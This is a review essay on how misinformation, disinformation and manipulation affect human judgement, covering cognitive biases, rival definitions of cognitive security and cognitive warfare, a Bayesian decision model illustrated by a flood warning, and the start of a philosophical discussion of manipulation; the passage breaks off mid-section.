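# Manipulation, disinformation and human judgement: rival definitions, evidence and defences

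## How people judge under uncertainty and how information can mislead them

People often have to choose before they know the facts, as when they decide whether to leave home ahead of a storm, take a new vaccine or believe a report from a war. They rely on information from others, which can be false, selective or arranged to push them towards a choice they would not otherwise make. Psychologists, military planners, philosophers and regulators all work on this problem, but they have different concerns. Military researchers tend to treat human judgement as a target to be defended, like a computer network. Philosophers ask when influence wrongs a person, even if it does no damage. Sceptics argue that the danger is greatly exaggerated.

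All of them rely on some account of how people form judgements. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2025) reviewed such accounts in *Decision-Making Amid Information-Based Threats in Sociotechnical Systems*, with funding from the US Air Force. Their broadest term, "information-based threat", means information presented in a way that can damage a person's judgement or decisions, whether or not the information is false.

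### The basic terms

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the sender intended. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* contrasts a mild case, the myth that lightning never strikes the same place twice, with the far more harmful claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads on purpose, as when a landlord forges a council notice to frighten his tenants out. Malinformation is true information that someone uses to mislead or harm, for instance by publishing a rival's medical records. According to Allred and colleagues, researchers have studied it much less than the false kinds.

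The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* draws one of these distinctions differently, using "misinformation" only for falsehoods that people share without meaning to cause harm. The difference matters little to anyone studying effects, since a false claim can mislead its reader whatever the sender intended.

Persuasion is wider than any of these, covering every attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them, including a doctor's advice to stop smoking. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to change what a population believes or does, such as a government running several hundred fake accounts that pose as local voters. Manipulation is roughly influence that gets round a person's reasoning or damages it, and where persuasion becomes manipulation is a separate dispute.

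### A flood warning

A judgement is an estimate of how likely something is, and a decision is a choice about what to do. Information can make either one worse without affecting the other.

A woman who lives beside a river estimates from the season and past years that the chance of a flood tonight is 20%. This starting estimate is her prior. She rates the harm of leaving at 30, in units of her choosing, to cover the hotel, the lost day's work and the nuisance. She rates being caught by the flood at 100 and staying through a dry night at 0. These ratings are her values. The average harm from staying is 20% of 100, or 20, which is less than 30, so she stays. Leaving becomes the better choice once the chance of a flood passes 30%.

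Flood forecasters reason in the same way. Verkade (2011) showed that the best time to issue a warning depends on how uncertain the forecast is and on the ratio of the user's cost of acting to the loss at stake.

Now an official warns of a flood. How much his warning should change her estimate depends on how much more often he warns when a flood is coming than when none is. Suppose he warns on 80% of the nights when a flood is coming and on 10% of the nights when none is, so a warning is eight times as likely if the flood is real. Out of 100 nights like this one, 20 bring a flood, and he warns on 16 of them. The other 80 stay dry, and he warns on 8 of them. A flood therefore follows 16 of his 24 warnings, or 67%. The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds of a flood were one to four before the warning, and multiplying them by eight gives two to one. Staying now has an average loss of 67,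 compared with 30 for leaving, so she leaves.

The number eight is her estimate of the source's credibility. She may have based it on the official's record, but people also use cruder cues. Allred and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted sources more if they seemed to share their worldview, and gave more weight to sources that seemed to have authority.

Hardly anyone does this arithmetic in practice. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders and found that experienced commanders match the scene to a pattern they remember, imagine how the obvious action would play out, and take it if it seems good enough. The arithmetic is still a useful standard for comparison because it separates the points at which a message can influence a judgement.

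### Three ways to keep her at home

Suppose someone wants her to stay. The blunt method is to lie about the river by forging a message from the gauging station that the water is falling. She gives the message the same weight as the warning, in the opposite direction, so the two cancel. Her odds drop from 2:1 back to 1:4, her estimate returns to 20%, and she unpacks.

The attacker could also target the official's credibility by spreading a story that he warns of a flood whenever it rains, to protect himself from blame. If she believes this, she will think he is just as likely to give a warning on a night without a flood as on a night with one. His warning then gives her no reason to raise her estimate, so she goes back to 20%. The story might be a lie, or it might rest on a real private email that somebody leaked and stripped of its context, which would make it malinformation.

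A third attacker makes leaving seem more harmful. After hearing a rumour about looters in empty houses, she rates the harm of leaving at 70 instead of 30. She still puts the chance of a flood at 67%, but leaving is now worth it only above 70%, so she stays even though her estimate of the flood risk is sound.

| What she has heard | Her chance of a flood | Leaving pays above | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
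| Nothing | 20% | 30% | Stays |
| The warning | 67% | 30% | Leaves |
| The warning and a false denial | 20% | 30% | Stays |
| The warning, from an official she no longer trusts | 20% | 30% | Stays |
| The warning and a looting rumour | 67% | 70% | Stays |

Suppose a flood is coming, and that evening a researcher asks her whether the statement "there will be no flood tonight" is true. After the forged message, she would say it is probably true, and the researcher would notice the error. After the smear on the official, she would give the same answer, but the researcher could not distinguish it from the answer of a neighbour who had never heard the warning. After the looting rumour, she would correctly say the statement is probably false, so the researcher would record no harm.

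Allred and colleagues criticise the field because most experiments ask people whether statements are true, and few look at what people then do. People's actions can differ from their beliefs. In one study they cite, people chose to share 16% of the headlines they had identified as false. Allred, Richardson and colleagues (2026) have since developed a mathematical model that treats belief, action and sharing separately, in *Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework*.

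For a whole town, the damage depends on how many people still act on the warning. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, write the average cost after a warning as qC + (1 − q)pL, where q is the chance that a person who is warned acts, C is the cost of acting, p is the chance of the flood and L is the loss. With the resident's numbers, the average cost per household is 30 if everyone acts, about 48 if half the town does, and 67 if no one does. Each of the three attacks lowers q, so counting the people who stayed behind would not show which attack was responsible.

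### The leanings that attacks exploit

The resident in the example reasons correctly from what she has heard. Real people also have predictable biases, most of which psychologists had described long before social media became a concern.

Truth bias is the tendency to believe what other people tell us. Bond and DePaulo pooled more than 200 studies in which people without special training judged whether messages were honest. According to the summary in *Increasing skepticism toward potential liars*, the judges called about 57% of messages true. They recognised 61% of the honest messages but only 47% of the lies, for an overall accuracy of 54%, slightly better than chance. In *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine (2021) explains that people believe by default until something triggers suspicion, which makes them right about honest messages and wrong about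 lies. According to *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, which draws on earlier research, the bias affects whether people err by believing lies or by doubting honest messages, but doesn't make them any better at spotting lies. It causes fewer errors when fewer people lie. Someone who believed every message would be right 95% of the time if 95% of messages were honest.

Truth bias, the tendency to believe what speakers say, may reverse online. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* describes a meta-analysis with more than 190,000 participants, who more often rejected true information than accepted false information. Truth bias in judging speakers is therefore weak evidence that internet users will believe anything they read.

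Repetition has a better-documented effect. In 1977 Hasher and colleagues had people rate the truth of unfamiliar statements, including the false claim that "divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". The participants rated a mixture of old and new statements two and four weeks later. *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts that they gave the repeated statements higher ratings, whether true or false. This is the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, it estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations. At that size, a repeated statement gets a higher truth rating than a new one about 60 times in 100.

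The usual explanation for why repetition increases belief is that familiar statements take less effort to process, and people read that ease as a sign of truth, which is often reasonable. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, point out that ease and truth frequently go together in the real world, which is how people learn the cue. They showed some trivia statements as many as 27 times, and belief kept rising with the number of repetitions, though later work describes the gains as shrinking. Prior conviction is not much protection. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* reports the effect in people whose own views contradicted the claims.

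Two results from Ye and colleagues limit what an attacker could expect. The effect was only 0.17 for news headlines, the material most relevant to political concerns, and only 0.10 when people had to judge whether a statement was true the first time they saw it.

Anchoring is the tendency for a number people have considered to pull their later estimates toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked for an estimate. According to *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?*, the median estimate was 25 among people who saw 10 and 45 among people who saw 65. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, more than twice the figure for repetition.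 The effect shrinks or disappears, however, when the number is random, as it was on the wheel, or when people see it without comparing anything to it. A number that looks relevant should therefore be more useful for manipulation, and it can be accurate. For example, telling the resident that "last time, only two houses in a hundred flooded" might hold down their estimate even if the river is much higher tonight.

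Under the affect heuristic, people use their general feeling about a thing to judge both its risks and its benefits, so something that feels bad seems both dangerous and useless. Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the best-known experiment on the heuristic with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text about either the risks or the benefits, and rated them again. Text that stressed high risk lowered the benefit ratings by about one point, and text that stressed high benefit lowered the risk ratings by 0.6 points. The exception was text that stressed low benefit, which did not raise the risk ratings. Efendic and colleagues warn that the results are consistent with the affect heuristic but don't prove it, since people may simply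 take "risky" to mean "bad".

Keller, Siegrist and Gutscher (2006) found in *The Role of the Affect and Availability Heuristics in Risk Communication* that people who looked at photographs of houses in flooded regions judged the risk of flooding to be higher. In the table, the looting rumour changes what the resident expects to lose by leaving but not her estimate of the flood risk. Judgement and decision are harder to separate in a real person, because a frightening rumour about leaving could also change her estimate of the flood risk if her fear affects her other judgements.

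The last of these tendencies, which psychologists call the continued influence effect, appears after a false claim has been corrected. In the standard experiment, which goes back to Johnson and Seifert among others, participants read 10 to 15 short messages about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early message blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one withdraws the claim. When asked afterwards what could have caused the explosions, participants still tend to mention the liquids. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that this happens even when they demonstrably remember the correction.

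The influence that misinformation keeps after a correction is easy to overstate. Corrections usually reduce people's reliance on a false claim, but often not to the level of people who never met it (*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*). In *Debunking*, a meta-analysis with 6,878 participants, corrections had an effect of 1.14 to 1.33 standard deviations, and the influence that survived them was 0.75 to 1.06. For scientific topics, Chan and Albarracin reported an average debunking effect of 0.11, which they could not distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* that corrections do work. The updated figures in Chan and Albarracin's reply largely reconcile the two positions, because the 0.11 combines two opposing effects, 0.39 for the correction itself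 and 0.34 for the surviving influence of the misinformation.

How such a residue affects behaviour depends on the decision. Suppose the gauging station disowns the forged message, but the resident still gives it half its former weight, so that it changes her odds by a factor of four instead of eight. Her estimate is then 33%, half of what it should be. This is a large error in her belief, but she still leaves because her estimate is above the 30% threshold. If leaving had cost her 35, the threshold would have been 35% and the same residue would have kept her at home.

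Allred and colleagues conclude from their review that attacks of this kind work through ordinary human thinking and create no new weakness. True information works through the same processes. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between the effect of repetition on true statements (0.46) and on false ones (0.33), so an agency that repeats an accurate flood warning benefits just as a liar would. Photographs of real floods frighten people into a higher estimate of the risk, which may be the correct one. This makes it hard to defend against the leanings. A resident who had learned to discount every message about the river would be safe from the forged denial, but she would also discount the official's warning, and her estimate would stay at 20%, where the attackers wanted it.

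## Cognitive security, or defending judgement as a target of attack

A defence that taught the resident to doubt every message would help the attackers, so anyone who wants to protect judgement has to say what protected judgement looks like. Researchers in computer security, psychology and the armed forces study this question as part of cognitive security, the protection of human judgement from hostile or misleading influence. They treat a person's decisions as an adversary's target, and many of them look for damage by examining those decisions.

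The argument starts from the adversary's goal. Whoever forged the message from the gauging station wanted the resident to stay in the house, and her false belief was only a means to that end. The smear on the official or the rumour about looters could have kept her there just as well. A defender who watches whether she leaves, as well as what she believes, will detect the harm from all three. By the same reasoning, a forged video that reaches a million people but changes none of their decisions has failed, and the defender can ignore it.

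Rushing, Hersch and Xu (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare*, develop this argument in military terms, using the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's description of fighting as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. An attacker can interfere at each stage by flooding the channels so that the other side cannot tell what has happened, framing events so that it misreads them, making its officers hesitate, or provoking them into harmful action or inaction. Rushing and colleagues distinguish this acute damage, which appears within minutes or days, from chronic damage, which builds up over weeks to years as people change their minds about whom to trust. Chronic damage makes acute damage easier to inflict, because a public that has stopped believing its ministries takes longer to accept their corrections in an emergency.

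They illustrate the contest with an invented country, Norland, whose government is negotiating an agreement to let allied forces use its bases. After a real but ambiguous accident in the allied supply effort, the adversary spends 72 hours filling local channels with the claim that foreign troops caused it. When officials disprove one story, the adversary switches to alleging a cover-up. The commander and the ministries have to decide whether to halt convoys, impose a curfew, publicly blame someone and keep to the timetable for the agreement. The propaganda works even if nobody at headquarters believes it, because staff lose hours establishing the facts, lawyers must clear each statement, and at least one operation pauses when it should have gone on.

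Rushing and colleagues would measure the damage from the defender's logs, by how long each decision took, how often the staff reversed it and how far it departed from thresholds they had set beforehand. They judge that the adversary wins, largely because it can write a new story faster and with fewer resources than several organisations need to check and answer one. They also wrote the scenario, so its outcome isn't evidence that attackers usually win, but the scenario does describe a way to lose that a survey of beliefs would miss.

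### From cognitive hacking to NATO

The idea of cognitive security came out of computer security. In 2002 George Cybenko, Annarita Giani and Paul Thompson used the term "cognitive hacking" for attacks that work by changing what a computer's users perceive and do. In a well-known case from August 2000, a forged press release about Emulex, an American maker of network equipment, cut the company's share price by more than half before the exchange halted trading, although the computers that carried the release worked as intended. In April 2017 Rand Waltzman of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, told a Senate subcommittee that the country needed "cognitive security", and proposed a centre outside government to develop it.

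"Cognitive warfare", conflict that targets an opponent's thinking and decisions, has a separate history. Dick's literature review, *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, traces the term to a 1996 paper and dates 94% of the scholarship to 2021 or later, after NATO had adopted the idea in 2020. *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) instead credits China's People's Liberation Army with introducing the concept more than a decade ago, and reports that military thinkers still disagree about whether a cognitive domain exists.

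NATO's chief scientist, Steen Søndergaard, has since published a research report on the subject. He says NATO's defence has three aims: to reduce adversaries' ability to influence the allies' behaviour, to raise human and technological thinking above its present level, and to keep operations going, or recover them, under attack. Three retired US officers, Charles Cleveland, Daniel Brookes and David Maxwell, welcomed the report in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare*. They summarise it as treating cognitive warfare as a fight for superiority in making decisions, with propaganda and cyber operations only as means to it. The second aim, to improve thinking as well as protect it, goes beyond computer security, where defenders try to keep a system working as it did before.

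### What has to happen before it counts as an attack

Users of the term "cognitive security" disagree about what it protects and from whom. According to Allred and colleagues (2026), the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point and NATO use it to mean protecting human thought and decisions from an adversary's manipulation and exploitation. Grahn and colleagues (2024), who studied Finnish citizens' views while Finland was joining NATO, use it more broadly for a capability to detect, control and counter harm from information. Grahn and Taipalus, in *Defining Comprehensive Cognitive Security in the Digital Era*, define it more strictly, as a state and a process in which malign influence is "incapable of altering human cognition".

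Ask and colleagues (2025) borrow most directly from computer security. They define cognitive security as "the state of having trusted boundaries protecting cognitive assets" against all unauthorised influence or access, and count AI systems and organisations among the assets. Rushing and colleagues define cognitive defences as the operations and capacities that protect minds from an adversary's manipulation and so keep decisions sound. Allred and colleagues define cognitive security as the degree to which people rely on truthful, constructive information over any other kind to reach judgements and decisions that fit the truth. They add "constructive" to exclude true statements used to mislead.

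| Definition | What it turns on | A case it includes | A definition that excludes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point and NATO | An adversary's intent; people at any level | An enemy keeps a pilot awake with noise so that she flies badly | Allred and colleagues, whose attacks consist of information |
| Grahn and colleagues (2024) | Harmful effect; level left open | A kind neighbour gives wrong advice about poisonous mushrooms | West Point and NATO, because there is no adversary |
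| Grahn and Taipalus | Malign intent and any effect on thinking; person and society | A hostile post sours a man's view of a neighbouring people, but he does nothing about it | Allred and colleagues, who do not count attitudes as an outcome |
| Ask and colleagues (2025) | Method, meaning unauthorised access; person, organisation or machine | A spy alters the data from which a navigation program learns, and its maker finds out before anyone uses it | Allred and colleagues, because no person has misjudged anything |
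| Rushing and colleagues | Adversary's intent and effect on decisions; person to population | Hostile stories wear down a nation's trust in its courts over several years | Allred and colleagues, who do not count trust as an outcome |
| Allred and colleagues | Effect on judgements and actions; person and team | A controller honestly gives a pilot the wrong heading, and she flies it | Rushing and colleagues, because there is no adversary |

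Intent is the most troublesome part of the definition in practice. A pilot who hears a wrong heading cannot tell whether an enemy or a tired controller sent it, and the same check would protect her in both cases. This favours a definition based on effect. But if the definition leaves out intent, every honest mistake becomes a security matter, and the field grows to include most of education and journalism. Allred and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a cognitive attack as an attempt to disrupt judgement, while leaving intent out of their measure of how secure a person is.

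Ask and colleagues use authorisation as their test. This works well for a computer, whose owner decides who may log in, but there is no equivalent list of who may influence a mind. For example, a citizen may learn from an anonymous, unauthorised pamphlet that her water is unsafe, while the ministry that hid the fact speaks through every authorised channel.

Grahn and Taipalus define cognitive security as a state in which malign influence cannot alter anyone's thinking. This is an ideal that no one reaches, because repetition, anchors and frightening pictures sway nearly everyone a little. Treating cognitive security as a matter of degree is more useful, since researchers can then compare two crews, or one crew before and after training. The definition by Allred and colleagues also requires people to use good information and resist bad, so a person who doubted everything would score poorly.

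### Broad and narrow cognitive warfare

Dick sorts definitions of cognitive warfare into minimalist and maximalist. Minimalists treat it as a branch of information warfare or psychological operations in which states deliberately manipulate information, mainly online and mainly against soldiers. Maximalists include non-state actors such as armed groups, add civilians and officials as targets, and count physical force as a method alongside words. They give more weight to the effect than to the intention. Both would count a government's fake account that tells enemy soldiers their general has fled, but only maximalists would count an air strike that planners choose for the shock it will cause.

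*Cognitive Warfare at the Crossroads* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) takes the broad view furthest, counting drugs that affect mood or alertness, directed energy that disrupts the brain, and gene editing as cognitive weapons. This breadth offers a reply to the objection that cognitive warfare is only psychological operations with better tools, since leaflets do not alter a soldier's brain chemistry in this way. The drawback is that an army cannot defend against a nerve-acting drug and a false rumour with the same training, law or staff.

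Robert Green narrows the term differently in Small Wars Journal's *Cognitive Warfare Runs on Data* (2026), defining cognitive warfare by the profiling of personal data, which lets an attacker fit a message to each person. On his account, leaflets dropped on a whole army are ordinary propaganda, but the theft of records from the hotel chain Marriott and the health insurer Anthem, which he attributes to Chinese state actors, was preparation for cognitive warfare. Much of the defence would then consist of privacy law and encryption. His definition assumes that personal profiles make messages much more effective, but he offers no measurements to support that.

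Dick prefers the maximalist view because it matches what armed forces now do and leaves room for new techniques. She concedes that the field lacks systematic studies of real cases, so nobody has tested whether the broad concept explains more than the narrow one. Her claim that cognitive warfare can occur without intent also fits poorly with her definition of it as action "to achieve a strategic advantage", which seems to require a purpose.

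A broad label also hides practical differences, as the psychologist Alessia Dorigoni argues in *Beyond Cognitive Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). An operation that exploits a person's existing opinions works differently from one that overwhelms an office with messages, and the two need different countermeasures. She also includes cases with no message at all, such as "sludge", the delays and complicated procedures that stop people acting on decisions they have already made. Dorigoni would replace the single label with separate "cognitive battles", each with its own safeguard, and focus on prevention.

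Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer, regards the argument about novelty as a distraction. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?*, he writes that psychological operations always aimed at an adversary's decisions, and that a new name does not address why earlier efforts failed. But he accepts that names matter for budgets, which is why the US Congress became involved.

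The Senate Armed Services Committee found that the Pentagon lacked "strategic clarity" on cognitive warfare and wanted a report on it, according to HSToday's *Pentagon Lags Behind China in Realizing Strategies for Cognitive Warfare*. Cleveland, Brookes and Maxwell write that the Pentagon had until 31 March 2026 to define cognitive warfare, relate the term to existing doctrine and say which organisations were responsible. It also had to assess the value of "narrative intelligence", meaning intelligence about the story an adversary is trying to build.

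Commentators generally say that the defence authorisation act for 2026 contains this demand. Rushing and colleagues say so too, but they cite the Senate committee's report on the bill. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* lists that report, from July 2025, separately from the act that President Trump signed on 18 December. This matters somewhat, because a committee's report instructs a department but doesn't bind it as a statute does.

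The Pentagon appears to have published no such definition. Green reported on 9 September 2026 that the deadline had passed without one. Members of Congress have gone ahead anyway. Cammack's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed an Office of Cognitive Security inside the Pentagon to coordinate its work against foreign influence "in the cognitive domain".

### A model that runs from attention to action

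Allred and colleagues wanted a definition that researchers could test in a laboratory, so they turned theirs into a mathematical model of one person handling one piece of information. In the model, the person attends to the information, then judges it, then acts.

Attention comes first because there is never enough of it. Someone who reads a claim may consider several hypotheses about it, such as the six points on a scale from 1, not truthful, to 6, very truthful. Attention that goes to some of them is lost to the others. Allred and colleagues take the formula for this limit from research on perception, where R(θ) is the resource a person spends on possibility θ and C is the person's total capacity:

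∫ R(θ) dθ ≤ C

How the person spreads this resource shapes the likelihood, which is how strongly the message seems to support each hypothesis:

L(H; y) = R_H[p(x̃ | x)](y)

Here p(x̃ | x) is the evidence in the world, R_H is the spread of attention over the hypotheses H, and L is the support that the message y gives each hypothesis after passing through that spread. Attention spread evenly over the hypotheses leaves the evidence undistorted. If attention is skewed towards the top of the scale, an uncertain claim looks truer than it should, and the person shows truth bias. If it is concentrated around a number that someone has just mentioned, the person shows anchoring. A source the person does not believe produces a flat likelihood, which supports every hypothesis equally.

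Judgement follows from Bayes' rule:

p(H | y) ∝ p(y | H) p(H)

The person multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by its likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1. The flood example used the same calculation with two hypotheses instead of six. A flat likelihood leaves the probabilities unchanged, which is why the resident went back to 20% once she stopped trusting the official.

For the action, Allred and colleagues use prospect theory, the account that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky gave of how people choose between risky options. The value V of an action A adds up its possible gains and losses:

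V_A = Σ π⁺ v(gain) + Σ π⁻ v(loss)

The function v turns an outcome into what it feels worth. A gain of size x counts as x^0.88 and a loss of size x as −2.25 × x^0.88, so a loss hurts more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. The weights π replace the probabilities because people give too much weight to small chances. With the usual settings, a 5% chance of a gain counts as about 13%. Feelings change the outcomes before v is applied. Fear of looters, for instance, makes the loss from leaving larger. The model selects the action with the highest value when the choice is between separate actions, and takes the average when the response is a rating on a scale.

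Allred and colleagues draw three measurable outcomes from the model. Discernment is how well a person tells true claims from false ones. A researcher should ask about matters relevant to the task, not about worldviews, and should not reward either answer, because the answers would then reflect what people want as well as what they believe. Task actions are what the person does, compared with what the truthful sources recommend. In their example, a pilot receives a false heading over the radio, and the measure is the course she flies. Sharing is whether the person passes false information to others on the same side, which excludes lies told to an enemy. The researcher has to observe sharing without prompting, because asking about it encourages people to stop and check the claim.

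A person can pass on one outcome and fail on another. After the forged denial, the resident fails on both discernment and action. After the looting rumour, she passes on discernment but fails on action, and if she repeats the rumour to her sister, she also fails on sharing. Teaching her to spot forgeries would not address her failures after the rumour, because she had already passed on discernment.

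The model also helps explain why some people are more exposed than others. The fire commanders' habit of matching a scene to a remembered pattern, for example, helps an attacker who knows the pattern. Surroundings matter too, since a shortage of oxygen in a cockpit changes how people weigh risks, and time pressure limits how much of the available information anyone can use. Allred and colleagues place occupations on a chart of such conditions, from space crews with little information to people at home on social media with a great deal. They acknowledge that they based these placements on judgement, not measurement.

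### Why a repeated claim gains belief

Allred and colleagues use the model to explain why people rate repeated statements as truer. In an illustration with invented weights, a person hears an unfamiliar claim and starts with all six ratings, from 1 to 6, equally likely, so her average is 3.5. Truth bias leads her to treat the claim as evidence for its own truth, with likelihood weights of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 for the six ratings. After one hearing, those weights are also her new estimate, before rescaling. When she hears the claim again, she multiplies that estimate by the same weights.

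| Times heard | Weights for ratings 1 to 6 | Chance of a 5 or 6 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 33% | 3.50 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 50% | 4.17 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 4, 4, 9, 9 | 64% | 4.64 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 8, 8, 27, 27 | 75% | 4.94 |

Each step of the arithmetic is correct Bayesian updating, but it is a mistake to count a repeat as new evidence. If the same person says the same thing three times, the second and third times add no information, so the average should stay at 4.17. The resident would make this mistake if she multiplied her odds by eight every time the radio broadcast the official's one warning. Two broadcasts would raise her estimate from 20% to 94%.

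The gains in the illustration shrink from 0.67 to 0.48 to 0.30, and real ratings show the same pattern. Allred and colleagues' own version accounted for 86% of the variation in Hassan and Barber's ratings (R² = 0.86), and a variant with one more adjustable number accounted for 89%.

That is a good fit to a single effect. But Allred and colleagues chose the spread of attention to produce truth bias, so the fit shows only that truth bias could generate the curve. The older explanation, ease of processing, also predicts a rise. A sharper test would use a case where the two explanations make different predictions. In the model, repetition doesn't change the belief of a reader who expects a statement to be as likely false as true. Allred and colleagues cite work by Jalbert (2023) in which a warning along these lines reduced the effect. A reduction fits their account, though a reader who fully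 accepted the warning should show no effect.

### Sharing what one knows to be false

People sometimes pass on headlines that they have themselves identified as false. A model of belief alone could not explain this, but this model can, because it includes the value people place on the outcomes of sharing. Suppose the resident gives the looting rumour a 30% chance of being true. Passing it on would raise her neighbours' esteem for her by 10 if it is true and lower it by 10 if it is false, while saying nothing is worth 0. With the usual settings of prospect theory, the possible gain contributes about 2.4 and the possible loss about −10.0, so sharing is worth −7.6 and she keeps quiet.

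If she were instead in an online group whose members enjoy a good story and hardly mind if it proves wrong, she might lose only 1 by sharing a false rumour. The loss would then contribute about −1.3 and the total value of sharing would be 1.1, so she would post the rumour even though she still thinks it is probably false. These numbers are also invented, but the simulation that Allred and colleagues ran follows the same logic. They set the value of not sharing at zero, so any positive value for sharing is enough for a person to share.

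They offer this as a reason why older adults share more false information than younger ones, although studies they cite find older people less susceptible to consumer fraud. Older people use social media more to keep in touch than to learn facts, so they gain more from the contact and lose less by being wrong. This is plausible, and it would mean that teaching people to spot falsehoods does little for those who already can. But the sharing result comes from a simulation with no data behind it, and a modeller can reproduce any gap between belief and sharing by choosing a large enough social reward. To test the explanation, a researcher would have to measure what people gain from sharing first, then use that to predict who will share.

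### What measurement by decisions leaves out

All three outcomes have to be measured against the truth, which Allred and colleagues treat as an objective reference point. This works well for facts such as a pilot's heading or the height of a river, but poorly for the questions that influence operations often raise, such as whether a war is worth fighting.

Allred and colleagues state that any of the three outcomes can be measured only if truthful information is also available to the person. This condition excludes attacks that suppress the truth completely, even though these serve the attacker better. A resident may drown because an attacker forged a denial beside the official's warning, or because the attacker cut the telephone line so that no warning arrived, but only the damage from the forgery can be measured.

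Allred and colleagues deliberately exclude trust, attitudes and ideology from the construct. They class these as indicators, which may influence judgements and actions but are not themselves evidence that someone is insecure. This keeps the construct measurable but leaves out what Rushing and colleagues call chronic damage. If a campaign spends five years teaching people to distrust their health agency, a measure of this kind would detect nothing until they refused good advice during an epidemic, which is later than a health minister would want to know.

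Livieratos doubts that anyone can measure damage to decisions in a real war, even with Rushing and colleagues' indicators. A commander may decide late because of propaganda, a quarrel on the staff, a broken radio or sensible caution, and nobody can observe the decision he would have made without the propaganda. Livieratos thinks that even observers inside the command centre could not separate these causes. The objection is sound for a single battle but weaker for defence, because a defender can run exercises on his own side. If organisers give forty crews the same scenario and send false messages to twenty of them, chosen at random, the difference between the groups estimates the effect of the messages. The crews might still behave differently when the danger was real.

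### War language and the power of the state

There is also a political objection, which concerns the language of war more than any measurement. Citizens accept censorship and secrecy in wartime that they would resist in peace. If their minds are described as a battlefield, officials can treat a damaging opinion as an enemy weapon and the person who spreads it as a combatant or a dupe. The maximalist definition makes this easier. Dick includes news platforms and social media influencers among the possible actors and does not regard intent as essential. A reporter who proves that an army lied about a massacre lowers the public's trust in that army, and a definition based on effect makes her article hard to distinguish from a hostile campaign. Rushing and colleagues list confidence in "authoritative decision processes" among the things a defender should preserve, but some authorities deserve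 to lose that confidence.

Americans were wary of military influence work even at the height of support for the war on terrorism. Livieratos recalls that Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, had to close a new Office of Strategic Influence after a single unproven allegation that it would plant false stories in the foreign press. In a CBS News poll of February 2002, 74% disapproved of the government's use of false stories. In polls from the same period, only 24% disapproved of strikes on terrorists when the strikes were likely to kill civilians. Disapproval of deliberate government deception is weak evidence of how people would regard a programme to protect their judgement.

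Defenders of cognitive security reply that protecting judgement differs from prescribing opinions. Rushing and colleagues want trust to be calibrated, meaning that it matches what an institution deserves, and they say that a defender need not remove every hostile story or secure unanimous belief. Green points out that American law and custom bar the military and the intelligence agencies from running influence operations against Americans. He wants to keep that barrier and protect the population through data security and civic education. The definition of Allred and colleagues does the most to meet the objection, because a citizen can despise the government and vote against it without scoring worse on any of their three outcomes.

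The reply is convincing for a cockpit, where the instruments can show who was right, but less so as the questions become more political. Allred and colleagues let the standard of truth vary with the "organizational anchor" a study adopts, so an army or a ministry could supply its own. If the standard is a ministry's account of a massacre, a citizen who believes the ministry scores as secure and one who believes a reporter who contradicts it scores as compromised, even if the reporter is right.

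## Manipulation as a wrong done to a person's reasoning

To measure whether manipulation has damaged a decision, we need a right answer to compare it with, and in politics people often disagree about what that is. Many philosophers avoid this problem by examining how someone influenced a person rather than what the person decided. They hold that manipulation wrongs her even if it causes no measurable damage.

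Suppose the resident by the river has a brother who has heard the flood warning and wants her out of the house. He doubts that she will listen to an argument about probabilities, so he falsely tells her that their mother has collapsed from worry. She leaves, and that night the river floods her kitchen. She made the right decision, and a researcher who checked only what she did would record no harm. On this view, she would still have good reason to be angry if she learned of the lie.

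*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "process harm", the wrong in how someone influences a person, from "outcome harm", the damage that follows. In this account, manipulation always involves process harm, but it causes outcome harm only if it works and the resulting change is bad for the person. The paper builds on 2024 work on persuasive AI by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, and treats manipulation as persuasion that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason.

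### Why it could be wrong without doing damage

A nudge steers a choice without forbidding anything, as when a cafeteria puts the salad at eye level. People go on disputing whether a nudge is manipulative even after they agree that it benefits the person nudged. If harm were the only objection to manipulation, that agreement would end the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) gives this as the reason hardly anyone defends the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms people.

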